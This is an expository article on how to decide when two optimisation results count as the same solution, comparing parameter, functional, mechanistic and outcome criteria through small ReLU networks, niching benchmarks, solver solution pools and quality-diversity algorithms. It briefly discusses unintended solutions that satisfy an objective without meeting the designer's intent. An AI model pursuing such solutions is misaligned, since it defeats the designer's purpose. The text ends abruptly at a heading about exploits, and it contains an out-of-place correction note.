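# When two results of an optimisation count as the same solution

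## What it means for two solutions to be the same

An optimisation procedure searches a space of candidates for ones that score well on an objective, a rule that gives every candidate a number. The candidates can be points on a surface, shapes for an antenna, computer programs or the weights of a neural network. An evolutionary algorithm searches by keeping the better members of a population and making altered copies of them. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces the error. A coding agent is an AI system that searches by editing a program until its tests pass. Whatever the procedure, a solution is a result that meets the stated objective to the required level.

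Repeated runs of a search often return different results. Ten runs may give ten networks with equal scores and no weight in common, so it is unclear whether the task has ten solutions or one. The answer depends on the criterion of sameness, the rule for deciding whether two solutions count as one. The diversity count is the number of distinct solutions under that criterion. People want this number for different reasons. An engineer may want a spare design in case the best one proves too expensive to build. Someone about to deploy a network may want to know whether any of the high scorers is an unintended solution, one that meets the stated objective but not the designer's intent. There is little reason to expect one criterion to serve both purposes.

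Four criteria recur, and each needs something different before anyone can apply it:

- Under the *parameter-distance criterion*, two solutions are the same if their parameters, the adjustable numbers that specify them, lie within a set distance of each other. This takes a way of measuring distance and a threshold, and both solutions must have the same list of parameters to begin with.
- Under the *functional* (or behavioural) *criterion*, they are the same if they give the same outputs on a stated set or distribution of inputs. This takes the inputs, plus a decision about how closely the outputs must agree. It takes no access to the inside of either solution.
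- Under the *mechanistic criterion*, they are the same if they compute their outputs by the same internal procedure. This takes a level of description, since any two procedures differ if one looks closely enough.
- Under the *outcome-level criterion*, they are the same if they reach the same score or end state, however they got there. This takes only a scorer.

Tamim (2025), in *Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics*, calls comparing networks weight by weight too strict and comparing only their test accuracy too loose. The first criticism seems right if the weights must match exactly. Counting two networks as the same when the distance between their weights is below a threshold is worse, because the same threshold can be too strict for some pairs and too loose for others.

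### Five networks that fit the same three points

A network small enough to write on one line shows how far the counts can diverge:

f(x) = v1·relu(w1·x) + v2·relu(w2·x) + s·x

Here relu, short for rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network has two such units, each with an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v, and a direct connection of strength s from input to output. The training data are the points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), the objective is zero error on them, and five runs return these results:

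| Network | (w1, v1, w2, v2, s) | Computes | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, −1, 1, 0) | absolute value of x | 1 |
| B | (−1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | absolute value of x | 1 |
| C | (1, 1, −1, −1, 0) | x | −1 |
| D | (2, 0.5, −1, 1, 0) | absolute value of x | 1 |
| E | (1, 2, 0, 0, −1) | absolute value of x | 1 |

The number of solutions is then anything from five to one:

| Criterion | Groups | Count |
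|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | A / B / C / D / E | 5 |
| Mechanism, up to reordering and rescaling units | A, B, D / C / E | 3 |
| Function, over all real inputs | A, B, D, E / C | 2 |
| Training outcome | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |

All five networks reproduce the three training points exactly, so they share one outcome. The training inputs are all zero or more, where |x| and x are the same function, so the points don't show which of the two the designer wanted. If the designer wanted y = x for every x, four of the five solutions are unintended, and the outcome criterion groups them with C, the only intended one. Computing f(−1) for each network is enough to identify all four. If the designer wanted |x|, C would be the unintended solution instead.

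The count of three treats A, B and D as one solution because they differ only by symmetries, which are changes of parameters that leave the computed function unchanged. B is A with its two units swapped. D is A with the first unit's incoming weight doubled and its outgoing weight halved, and these changes cancel because relu(2x) = 2·relu(x). Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, work through both symmetries for a network with one hidden layer. Each unit can be rescaled by its own positive factor, and d units can be ordered in d! ways. Here, every setting of the form (a, 1/a, −b, 1/b, 0) with positive a and b computes |x| in the same way as A. Infinitely many parameter settings therefore share A's mechanism, so the count of five by exact parameters mostly reflects how many times someone ran the search.

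### The level of description

No reordering or rescaling turns A into E, which computes |x| as 2·relu(x) − x. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that those two changes preserve the function of every ReLU network, but that some networks have further equivalents. Deng and colleagues prove that, for the fully connected, convolutional and residual architectures they treat, no other change of parameters that meets a strong smoothness condition preserves the function across the whole parameter space. But their formula for a fully connected network has no direct term like s·x, and including that term allows one more symmetry. Because relu(z) = relu(−z) + z, flipping the sign of w2 and adding the old product v2·w2 to s leaves every output unchanged. Applied to A, this gives (1, 1, 1, 1, −1), which has two identical units. Merging them gives E. If the flip and the merge are regarded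 as mere rewriting, A and E share a mechanism, and the count falls from three to two.

The count of mechanisms can also rise. E's second unit has an outgoing weight of zero, and *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) points out that the incoming weights of such a unit can take any value without changing the function. If w2 is set to 7 in E, no reordering or rescaling recovers the original network. Applied literally, the criterion would count these as two mechanisms, even though they differ only in a unit that contributes nothing.

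Computer scientists have argued over the same difficulty for programs. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, distinguishes programs, algorithms and functions. Many programs implement mergesort, many others implement quicksort, and both algorithms compute the function that sorts a list. He grants that deciding when two programs implement the same algorithm is subjective, and that different purposes may call for different relations. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows why. One version replaces the larger number by its remainder on division by the smaller, while the other subtracts repeatedly. For 21 and 6, the first takes two remainders and the second takes four subtractions. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, observe that most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, although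 the subtraction version is slower and could be carried out by a child who cannot divide. A low-level description can remove such distinctions as well as add them. On a Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer) that stores numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the two versions no longer differ.

### The choice of inputs

The functional criterion looks firmer than this, but it depends heavily on which inputs are compared. Using all inputs is the cleanest choice and usually the least practical, because proving two networks the same takes an argument that covers every input, even though a single disagreement is enough to prove them different. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks agree to within a tolerance is coNP-complete. A counterexample is therefore easy to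 check, but no known method rules out counterexamples efficiently in every case.

In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) test directly whether two networks are equivalent. They write both networks, together with the claim that their outputs differ, as one logical formula and give it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they typically include an input on which the networks disagree. If it establishes that there are none, the networks are equivalent. Eleftheriadis and colleagues report that the method does not scale to networks of realistic size, including those that people use on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Yanofsky notes that for programs in general, no procedure can decide in every case whether two of them compute the same function.

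Most users do not need two solutions to agree on every input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers replacing an image classifier with a smaller, faster one. Requiring the same label on every possible image would include vast numbers of meaningless noise images, so the book proposes requiring it only on images that resemble a chosen set. This is sensible, but it also allows unintended solutions to pass. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that high agreement on a given set may only mean that its inputs were easy. Differences tend to be larger on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a different kind from the training data. In the five-network example, every negative number is such an input, and tests on positive numbers alone would never distinguish C from the rest.

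### Thresholds and transitivity

Counting solutions requires sorting them into groups that do not overlap. A relation does this if it is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive (X is the same as itself), symmetric (if X is the same as Y, then Y is the same as X) and transitive (if X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z). Exact equality of parameters, function or score has all three properties. "Within distance r" is not transitive, because X and Z can be more than r apart even if both are within r of Y.

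Suppose two solutions are close if the straight-line distance between their lists of five parameters is within 2.1. A is then close to D (1.12 away), C (2) and E (2), and C is close to E (2). No other pair is close. C and D are 2.29 apart, so they are not close to each other even though A is close to both. B is 2.83 from A and is not close to any of the others either.

Even with the distances and radius fixed, the number of distinct solutions depends on how they are grouped, so a count means little without the grouping procedure. If groups may grow by chaining, with each member close to at least one other, there are two solutions at this radius: {A, C, D, E} and {B}. If all members of a group must be close to each other, there are three, which can be formed in two ways: {A, C, E}, {D}, {B} or {A, D}, {C, E}, {B}. One can also pick a solution, group it with everything within the radius, and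 repeat with the rest, much as optimisation benchmarks do with a "niche radius". This gives two groups when starting from A and three when starting from D.

De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, treat this as a general problem about criteria of identity. When a plausible criterion is not transitive, they look for the equivalence relation that departs from it least, counting each pair added or removed as a mistake. Working "from above" means only adding pairs, which always gives a unique answer, while working "from below" means only removing them, which often gives several. Their proposal allows both adding and removing pairs, and in their example with five objects it makes two mistakes, against four from above and three from below. For the networks at radius 2.1, chaining adds two pairs (C–D and D–E), while the grouping {A, C, E}, {D}, {B} removes only one (A–D) and so comes closest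 to the original distances.

That grouping is a poor account of what the networks compute. It puts C with A and E, although C computes a different function from them, and it separates D from A, although they compute the same function. De Clercq and Horsten count departures from the original criterion. For counting solutions, departures from the purpose matter more, and they come in two kinds. A merging error treats two results as the same solution when they differ in a way that matters for the purpose, and a splitting error treats two results as different solutions when they don't.

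If the purpose is to tell functions apart, the radius of 2.1 is wrong about six of the ten pairs, even before any grouping procedure is applied. A–C and C–E are merging errors, and A–B, B–D, B–E and D–E are splitting errors. A radius just under 2 removes both merging errors but adds a fifth splitting error, A–E. Removing all the splitting errors requires a radius of at least 3.64, the distance from B to D, which groups C with every other solution. No radius gets every pair right, because A is nearer to C, which computes a different function, than to B, which computes the same one. Rescaling makes the problem worse, because (1000, 0.001, −1, 1, 0) still computes |x| but lies about 999 from A.

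Measuring distance between outputs instead does not avoid the problem. Replacing v2 in network A with a number t that falls from 1 to −1 in steps of 0.1 gives 21 networks, from A to C, all with zero training error. The output at −1 is t. On inputs between −1 and 2, neighbouring networks never differ by more than 0.1, while the two ends differ by 2. With a tolerance of 0.15 on those inputs, chaining yields one solution, and requiring every pair in a group to agree yields at least 11. Exact comparison yields 21. Chaining groups the intended solution with its unintended opposite because no single step between them exceeds the tolerance.

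Eleftheriadis and colleagues state formally that exact functional equivalence is an equivalence relation, while agreement within a tolerance need not be. For classifiers, they also offer a transitive alternative, which counts two networks as the same if they always pick the same top class. If one network outputs (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for an input and another outputs (0.25, 0.6, 0.15), they agree on that input because both pick the second class. This criterion restores non-overlapping groups, but it puts two networks with almost identical outputs in different groups if a class boundary runs between those outputs.

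Blass and colleagues conclude that no single equivalence relation captures "the same algorithm", partly because small changes that each seem to preserve an algorithm can add up to a different one. Quicksort begins by choosing a pivot, an element around which to divide the list, and a common variant takes the median of three elements. Using a few more elements would hardly make it a new algorithm, but if the pivot is the median of the entire list, finding it is practically as hard as the sorting it was meant to help with. Their stronger argument is arguably that what counts as the same algorithm varies with purpose. They consider this variation more important than variation in opinion, and call an all-purpose notion "pie in the sky".

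*Correction to the last sentence above, which slipped into the first person. It should read: "The stronger part of their case concerns purpose: they call variation in purpose more important than variation in opinion, and an all-purpose notion 'pie in the sky'."*

Others are less pessimistic about narrower domains. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines a relation for programs that map a fixed number of input bits to a fixed number of output bits, and claims only that it captures the intuition to a reasonable degree. A later paper with the same title as Blass and colleagues', *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no question with distances between programs that compute the same function. This avoids the problem with transitivity, but the problem returns when someone wants to count distinct algorithms,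 because counting requires a threshold.

### When one criterion refines another

Criterion P refines criterion Q if any two solutions that are the same under P are also the same under Q. The number of distinct solutions under P is then at least the number under Q. In the five-network example, each criterion refines the next: exact parameters, mechanism up to reordering and rescaling, function over all real inputs, and training outcome. This is why the counts, which are 5, 3, 2 and 1, never rise from one criterion to the next.

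The ordering fails if parameters only have to match to within a threshold such as 2.1, since A and C are that close and compute different functions. It also fails if the mechanism is described loosely. The description "one unit responds to positive inputs, the other to negative inputs, and the output is a weighted sum" fits both A and C. Their hidden units respond identically to every input, because the two networks differ only in the outgoing weight v2. Klabunde and colleagues allow for this case when they say that a difference in function implies a difference in internal activations at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for it.

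Two solutions that are functionally the same are guaranteed the same outcome only if the comparison covers every input that the scorer uses. A and C are functionally the same on all inputs of zero or more, but a scorer that later includes x = −1 will give them different scores.

Two programs with identical outputs can also count as different solutions if the score depends on anything besides outputs. Blass and colleagues describe two ways of feeding one program's result into another, both of which produce the same output. One stores the intermediate result, runs in time proportional to the length of the input, and uses a comparable amount of memory. The other recomputes each character of the intermediate result whenever it is needed, which takes very little memory but, in general, quadratic time. On a device with little memory, only the second may finish, but where time and memory are both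 plentiful, the difference is an implementation detail.

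## Counting peaks in an optimisation benchmark

Designers of evolutionary algorithms often want a search to return several good solutions so that someone can choose among them later. To compare such algorithms, they need test functions with several equally high peaks and a rule for counting how many peaks a search found. *Benchmark Functions for CEC’2013 Special Session and Competition on Niching Methods* (Li, Engelbrecht and Epitropakis) provided both for a competition at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). Its set of 20 problems is still the standard, and *A Landscape-Aware Differential Evolution for Multimodal Optimization Problems* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the set used in the latest CEC competition.

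Each problem is a formula with known global optima, the points where it reaches its greatest value. An algorithm returns a list of candidates, and the fitness of a candidate is the value of the formula at that point. The count then goes as follows:

1. Sort the candidates by fitness, best first.
2. Take the next candidate, and skip it if its fitness differs from the known peak height by more than ε, the accuracy level.
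3. Measure its straight-line distance to every solution accepted so far. If any of them lies within r, the niche radius, skip the candidate as a duplicate. Otherwise accept it as a new solution.
4. Continue to the end of the list. The number of accepted solutions is the number of peaks found.

Step 2 applies an outcome-level condition, and step 3 applies the parameter-distance criterion to whatever passes it. The score is the peak ratio:

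PR = (NPF₁ + NPF₂ + … + NPF_NR) / (NKP × NR)

Here NPFᵢ is the number of peaks found in run i, NKP is the number of known peaks, and NR is the number of runs, which the competition sets at 50. An algorithm that finds 12 of 18 peaks in every run scores 0.667. Li and colleagues repeat the count at five accuracy levels (0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001) and rank algorithms by their average peak ratio over all problems and levels.

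### Eighteen optima in nine pairs

The two-dimensional Shubert function shows how much the count owes to r. It is

F(x₁, x₂) = −g(x₁)·g(x₂), where g(x) = Σ j·cos((j+1)x + j) for j = 1 to 5,

with both coordinates between −10 and 10. The function g reaches its maximum, about 14.508, at −7.0835, −0.8003 and 5.4829. It reaches its minimum, about −12.871, at −7.7083, −1.4251 and 4.8581. F is greatest when one coordinate comes from the first list and the other from the second. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 global optima, all with a height of about 186.73.

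They lie in nine close pairs. One pair is (−0.8003, −1.4251) and (−1.4251, −0.8003). Each coordinate differs by 0.6248, so the two points are √2 × 0.6248 ≈ 0.884 apart, and the nearest optimum outside the pair is about 5.69 away. For an algorithm that returns all 18 optima exactly, the procedure gives:

| Niche radius r | Peaks counted | Peak ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the benchmark's setting) | 18 | 1.0 |
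| 0.88 | 18 | 1.0 |
| 0.89 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.5 |

At a radius r of 0.89, this algorithm scores no better than one that finds a single member of each pair. Once r passes 5.69, the count also depends on the order of the candidates, which is arbitrary because all 18 are equally high. At r = 5.7, one order gives nine peaks and another gives seven.

A different criterion can also give a diversity count of nine but group the optima differently. If x₁ and x₂ were the settings of two identical valves, swapping them would make no difference to the engineer, and the 18 optima would again reduce to nine designs. Only three of the nine close pairs are swaps of each other, though, so the other six groups would change. For example, (−7.0835, 4.8581) would be grouped with its swap, (4.8581, −7.0835), which is 16.9 away, instead of with its close neighbour, (−7.7083, 5.4829).

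Step 2 needs the peak height to a finer precision than the accuracy level ε. Li and colleagues list a height of 186.731 for this function, but the true maximum is about 186.73091, which is 0.00009 lower. If the listed height is used as is, a candidate exactly on an optimum fails at the strictest level. That is probably why both their baseline algorithms score exactly 0.000 there, after scoring 0.107 and 0.434 at the second-strictest level. Later scoring presumably uses a more precise height, since Maree, Alderliesten and Bosman (2019) report a perfect average over all five levels in *Benchmarking HillVallEA for the GECCO 2019 Competition on Multimodal Optimization*.

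### Choosing a radius without knowing the peaks

Li and colleagues require the radius r to be no greater than the distance between the two closest global optima. Checking this requires knowing where the optima are, and finding only a few of them may not help much. In the benchmark's Vincent function, sin(10·log x) averaged over the coordinates, the gaps between neighbouring peaks along one axis grow from 0.29 to 3.6. A radius that seems small enough compared with the wide gaps would merge peaks where the gaps are narrow.

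A radius can also be too small. The benchmark's Equal Maxima function, sin⁶(5πx) between 0 and 1, has five peaks, and its radius r is set to 0.01. With ε at 0.1, any point within 0.0119 of a peak passes step 2. Candidates at 0.0885, 0.1 and 0.1115 all pass and are all on the first peak, but they are more than 0.01 apart, so the procedure counts three solutions. The error disappears at the next accuracy level, where the region that passes step 2 around each peak is only about 0.0074 wide. So r has to be larger than the region that passes on one peak and smaller than the gap to the next peak. Both limits depend on the shape of the function near its optima.

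None of this is a serious objection to the benchmark, because its designers have the formulas and use ε and r only to score the final results, never to guide the search. The counting rule becomes difficult to use when someone applies it to a problem whose answers are unknown.

In the survey *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization*, Wong (2015) counts peaks in the design of a holographic grating, an optical component with fine grooves. The task is to choose four angles and four distances that minimise the error in groove spacing. Wong counts a candidate as a distinct peak if its error is below 0.0001 and no peak already accepted lies within a distance of 0.1. The distance of 0.1 came from earlier benchmark work, which counted a known peak as found if a candidate lay that close to it. Wong concedes that this distance may not suit the grating problem "because the landscape is unknown", but calls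 it the best choice available.

The results give reason to take the concession seriously. Each algorithm kept a population of 50 candidates, and the most successful algorithm ended with an average of 45.5 "distinct peaks", so at this radius almost every member of its population counted as a separate solution. Some of the algorithms required a niche radius or species distance, which Wong set to 1000, ten thousand times the radius used for counting.

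There may not be 45 separate peaks. The error depends on the eight variables only through four quantities, and it is zero when all four are zero. Four equations in eight unknowns usually have a continuous family of solutions, if they have any. The 45 peaks could therefore be points on one connected surface, in which case a larger population would probably have produced a larger count. This might not matter to an engineer. Wong explains that constraints from other components are too difficult to write into the objective, so engineers want several configurations to try out. Two distant points on one surface serve that purpose about as well as two separate peaks, so grouping the whole surface as one solution would be a merging error.

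### Looking for a valley between two candidates

To decide whether two candidates are on the same peak, the hill-valley test evaluates the function at points on the straight line between them. *Real-Valued Evolutionary Multi-Modal Optimization driven by Hill-Valley Clustering* (Maree, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2018) states the test for minimisation, where a hill separates two valleys. For maximisation, the candidates count as different peaks if any test point is lower than both of them, because there is then a valley between them. Otherwise they count as the same peak.

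On the Shubert function, one test point is enough to show that two close candidates are separate peaks. The midpoint of (−0.8003, −1.4251) and (−1.4251, −0.8003) has two equal coordinates, so F there is minus the square of a number and can't be above zero, while F is 186.73 at both candidates. The other eight pairs behave the same way because g repeats every 2π. The test doesn't need a radius or the known peak height.

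It does need a number of test points. Early uses fixed this at five, whereas Maree and colleagues let it grow with distance:

N = 1 + ⌊distance / L⌋, with L = (V/n)^(1/d)

V is the volume of the search space, n is the number of candidates and d is the number of dimensions. L is roughly the spacing the candidates would have if they were spread evenly. For 100 candidates in a 20-by-20 square, L is 2, so two candidates 5 apart get three test points.

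Unlike comparing a distance with a radius, testing for a valley requires evaluating the objective, once for each test point. The test stops at the first point that reveals a valley, so it takes longest when the two candidates share a peak and every point has to be evaluated. Wong mentions a calculation in fluid dynamics that takes over ten hours. With five test points, confirming that two such designs are the same would take more than two days. Maree and colleagues limit the number of comparisons by testing each candidate only against its nearest better neighbours, at most d + 1 of them. Even so, in their 2019 follow-up they found that the algorithm used many evaluations on the Shubert function's many low peaks, which it later discarded. They now skip the test for low-scoring candidates that are already close together.

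The test can err in both directions. It merges two peaks when every test point misses the valley between them. On Equal Maxima, a single test point between the peaks at 0.1 and 0.5 falls at 0.3, which is another peak, so the test finds no valley. Five points would detect a valley here, but a narrow enough valley can lie between any fixed set of points, and each added point requires another function evaluation.

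Splitting errors occur because the hill-valley test checks points along a straight line. The function −(x² + y² − 1)², for example, reaches its maximum at every point on the circle of radius 1. A path along the circle connects any two of these points without losing height, but the straight line between them passes through lower values inside the circle. The test therefore separates any two points that lie exactly on the circle, however close they are, and the count equals the number of candidates. Adding more test points does not help. If Wong's gratings do lie on a curved surface of this kind, the test could overcount them too.

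The test does very well on the benchmark. Maree and colleagues report that every solution their 2019 algorithm returned was a distinct global optimum, on all 20 problems. They used no problem-specific tuning, so the test matched the scoring rule without using the answers, on which the rule's radii depend. This is good evidence that the test works for functions with well-separated peaks, which make up most of the benchmark.

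Peaks are features of the objective, and an objective can omit what the designer cares about. Researchers apply the same idea to trained neural networks when they measure the "loss barrier" between two sets of weights. Among the five small networks discussed earlier, every network on the line from A to C fits the training data, so the test counts A and C as the same solution even though one is intended and the other is not. A and B differ only in the order of their units, but the test counts them as different solutions because the network midway between them outputs zero for every input and does not fit the training data.

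### When only the integer variables count

Some problems divide naturally into choices that make a solution different and details that don't. A company might have to decide which warehouses to open and how many tonnes each should ship. Opening a warehouse is a yes-or-no decision, which a model represents as an integer variable, while the tonnage is continuous. Gurobi, a commercial solver for such mixed problems, can keep a pool of good solutions instead of only the best. If two open warehouses can each supply a customer's 10 tonnes at the same cost, there are infinitely many ways to split the order between them, all optimal.

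Gurobi's *Subtleties and Limitations*, an older documentation page, defines two solutions as equivalent if they agree on all integer variables and on any continuous variables in special ordered sets. These sets are constraints that let only one or two of a list of variables be nonzero. The solver discards a solution equivalent to one already in its pool. Otherwise, the pool could fill up with solutions that differ only in the remaining continuous variables.

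For an ordinary linear model, the hill-valley test would give the same result on those details, because once the integers are fixed, every point on the line between two valid plans is also valid and its cost lies between theirs. This argument fails for models with special ordered sets. If a constraint lets only one of two warehouses supply the customer, shipping everything from either is valid, but shipping half from each is not.

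The current documentation, Gurobi's *Solution Pool*, has a more complicated rule. Two solutions are now equivalent if they meet either of two conditions:

- In the presolved model, which is the simplified version that the solver actually works on, they agree on all integer variables and on any continuous variables in special ordered sets or bilinear constraints (those that multiply two variables together).
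- In the original model, they agree on every variable.

In Gurobi's *Question about solution pool*, a support thread, a user asks whether two solutions in the pool can have exactly the same yes-or-no decisions. The answer is yes, because Gurobi compares integers in the presolved model. The thread suggests checking for duplicates afterwards, or turning presolve off, which will probably slow the solver.

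Users can also specify which differences matter. Gurobi's *PoolIgnore* describes a setting that marks a variable as irrelevant to the comparison. If several solutions differ only in marked variables, the pool keeps the one with the best objective. A manager deciding which warehouses to open could mark all the shipping quantities. A dispatcher who has to book trucks for those warehouses would leave them unmarked, since two plans that open the same warehouses may need different trucks on different roads.

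## Evolved shapes compared by parameters and by form

Gurobi's users can mark a variable as irrelevant because they know beforehand what it controls. Shape design rarely allows this, since very different parameter settings can produce the same outline. Hagg, Preuss and colleagues (2021) studied the consequences in *An Analysis of Phenotypic Diversity in Multi-Solution Optimization*, using the simple problem of designing symmetric eight-sided polygons.

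Each polygon has a genome of 16 numbers. Eight set how far the corners lie from the centre, and eight set how far each corner turns away from its default direction. A program draws the polygon as a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is the phenotype, the form that the genome produces. The objective is point symmetry, meaning the shape looks the same after half a turn. The program places 1,000 evenly spaced points on the outline and pairs each with the point halfway round. The error E adds up how much the two points in each pair differ in their distance from the centre. Fitness is 1/(1 + E), so a perfectly symmetric shape scores 1.

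Hagg and colleagues compared three approaches to finding many solutions. Multi-objective optimisation looks for the best trade-offs between several objectives, and an algorithm called NSGA-II represented it. Multimodal optimisation looks for separate good places in parameter space, as the peak-counting algorithms do, and restarted local search represented it. Quality diversity looks for good solutions that differ in chosen features of their form or behaviour. For this the team wrote an algorithm of their own, Voronoi-Elites, which keeps an archive of limited size:

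1. Pick members of the archive at random, copy them with small random changes, and add the copies.
2. If the archive is now too large, find the two members closest to each other and delete the less fit of the two.
3. Repeat step 2 until the archive fits, then return to step 1.

The same algorithm can keep solutions apart by parameters or by form, because it can judge which solutions are closest by their 16 genes or by the area and circumference of their shapes.

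Because the user sets the size of the archive, the number of solutions in it is no measure of diversity. Hagg and colleagues used three other measures, and calculated each of them once from the genes and once from the number of pixels in which two images differ:

- *Sum of distances to nearest neighbour* adds up how far each solution is from the one most like it.
- *Solow-Polasky diversity* estimates an effective number of species. For two solutions at distance d it equals 2/(1 + e^(−θd)), which rises from 1 for identical solutions towards 2 for distant ones. The user has to choose θ, which does much the same job as a niche radius. The team set it to 1 for genes and 100 for pixels.
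- *Pure diversity* builds up the set one solution at a time, adding each newcomer's distance to its nearest predecessor, in whichever order gives the largest total.

### Eight genomes for one octagon

If a regular octagon has all its corners at distance 1 from the centre, turning it by 45 degrees moves each corner into its neighbour's place. The picture stays the same, although eight of the 16 genes change. Repeating the turn gives eight genomes in total for the same octagon. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this genetic neutrality, meaning that different parameters produce the same form. Reordering the units in a neural network has a similar effect.

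With angles in radians, one such turn moves the genome by √8 × π/4 ≈ 2.22. A visibly smaller octagon, with its corners at distance 0.8, is 0.57 from the original. So under the parameter-distance criterion, two different octagons are closer together than two descriptions of the same octagon.

An archive holding all eight genomes looks diverse when measured by genes: the sum of distances to nearest neighbour is 17.8, and Solow-Polasky diversity (with θ = 1) is about 6.6 species. When distances are measured in pixels, the sum is 0 and the diversity is one species. The objective does not remove the copies, because all eight are perfectly symmetric. Voronoi-Elites can keep all eight if it compares genes, but if it compares area and circumference, the copies are at distance zero from each other and it removes the surplus ones first.

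The opposite problem, which Hagg (2021) calls sensitivity in *Discovering the preference hypervolume*, occurs when a small change in the genome produces a large change in form. He draws three curves with visibly different shapes whose genomes differ only in the height of one control point (0.99, 1.00 or 1.01). In a parameter-based count, neutrality causes splitting errors and sensitivity causes merging errors. As with the five small networks, adjusting the threshold can't fix both.

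### Which rankings depend on the measure

The team first ran both versions of Voronoi-Elites with archives of 25 to 400 solutions and five runs per setting. They plotted the diversity values and described their order in words, but did not tabulate them. At 25 solutions the two versions were about equally diverse. In larger archives, comparing genes gave greater diversity in genes, and comparing features gave greater diversity in pixels. Comparing genes also gave more symmetric shapes on average, though the gap narrowed as archive size approached 400.

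Each version did best in roughly the space where it was designed to spread out, so some of this is unsurprising. But the result isn't entirely circular, because Voronoi-Elites worked with only two features, while the test compared whole images.

With 400 solutions from each method, Voronoi-Elites using shape features had the greatest pixel diversity, followed by restarted local search and then NSGA-II. The first two swap places on fitness, because every solution from restarted local search was maximally symmetric. We can infer little about multi-objective optimisation in general from NSGA-II's poor result, because its two objectives here were a large area and a short circumference, and the best trade-offs between them are circles of different sizes.

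Hagg and colleagues also varied the amount of neutrality by changing the limits on the genes. The corners' default directions are 45 degrees apart, so a corner that can turn at most 22.5 degrees either way cannot pass the midpoint between its default direction and its neighbour's, which makes relabelling nearly impossible. They tested limits from 9 to 180 degrees. The advantage of Voronoi-Elites in pixel diversity was clearest at limits above 22.5 degrees. This fits the neutrality explanation, but wider limits also make new shapes possible, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

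Hagg and colleagues recommend multimodal optimisation when each form has only one genome or when someone wants to refine the best solutions by local search. They recommend quality diversity early in a design process, when it is still unclear which properties to optimise and some loss of fitness is acceptable.

### Fixing the distance in advance

A user who only needs a handful of alternatives can avoid counting solutions. Santoni, Raponi and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the Diversity-Fitness Trade-Off in Black-Box Optimization*, fix the number of solutions k and a minimum distance between any two of them, then look for the set with the best average score. For f(x) = x², which has a single minimum at zero, the best three solutions at least 1 apart are −1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.67. At a minimum distance of 2, they are −2, 0 and 2, and the average worsens to 2.67. If the user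 counted peaks instead, only one of the three would qualify in either case.

The team selected such sets from the points that existing algorithms had evaluated on 24 standard test functions. Uniform random sampling did surprisingly well, especially in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, with 1,000 evaluated points and k = 5, algorithms designed to find optima generally did better at a minimum distance of 3, but random sampling dominated at 15 because those algorithms concentrate on the best regions and leave few good points far apart. Santoni, Dürr and Doerr (2025), in *Cascading CMA-ES Instances for Generating Input-diverse Solution Batches*, later built an algorithm for the task. It runs several searches in parallel and keeps later ones out of regions passed down from earlier ones. They report that it clearly outperforms random sampling, multimodal algorithms and the standard version of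 the same search.

*Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions* (2025) points out that one can instead fix a minimum quality and make the distances between solutions as large as possible. Either way, the usefulness of the result depends on how distance is measured. Santoni and colleagues measure it between parameters, so on the polygon problem a request for five solutions at least 2.2 apart could return the same octagon five times, with a perfect average score.

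### One solution per cell

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), is a widely used quality-diversity algorithm. The user chooses some features and divides the range of each into bins, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random solution from the grid, alters it, and works out which cell the new solution belongs in. If that cell is empty, the algorithm puts the new solution there. Otherwise, it keeps only the fitter of the two. Researchers often measure diversity by counting the filled cells.

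Unlike a distance threshold, a grid always produces groups that do not overlap, but the user has to decide where the boundaries run. The example here uses six rectangles, given as width by height: 2×2, 1×4, 4×1, 1×5, 2×4 and 3×3. All are point-symmetric, so they would do equally well on the polygon objective. Bins start at zero, and a value on a boundary belongs to the upper bin.

| Features and bin width | Rectangles sharing a cell | Filled cells |
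|---|---|---|
| Area, bins of 5 | 2×2, 1×4, 4×1 / 1×5, 2×4, 3×3 | 2 |
| Circumference, bins of 1 | 1×4, 4×1 / 1×5, 2×4, 3×3 | 3 |
| Area, bins of 1 | 2×2, 1×4, 4×1 | 4 |
| Area and circumference, bins of 1 | 1×4, 4×1 | 5 |
| Width and height, bins of 1 | none | 6 |

In the first row, the 1×5 rectangle (area 5) shares a cell with the 3×3 square (area 9) rather than with the 1×4 rectangle (area 4), which it resembles much more. The last two rows differ in whether a rectangle counts as the same design after a quarter turn. The turn matters when fitting a window into a wall but not when cutting loose tiles.

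In a similar example from biology, Hagg puts beavers and fire ants in the same cell if the feature is whether they can cross a river, since the ants link up into a raft, but in different cells if the feature is whether they fit into confined spaces. Adding features separates more cases but quickly increases the computation needed, because with ten bins per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. Hagg and colleagues also warn against comparing archives built on different features by how many cells they fill, because the choice of reference grid biases the comparison towards one of them.

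### When an exploit takes the cell

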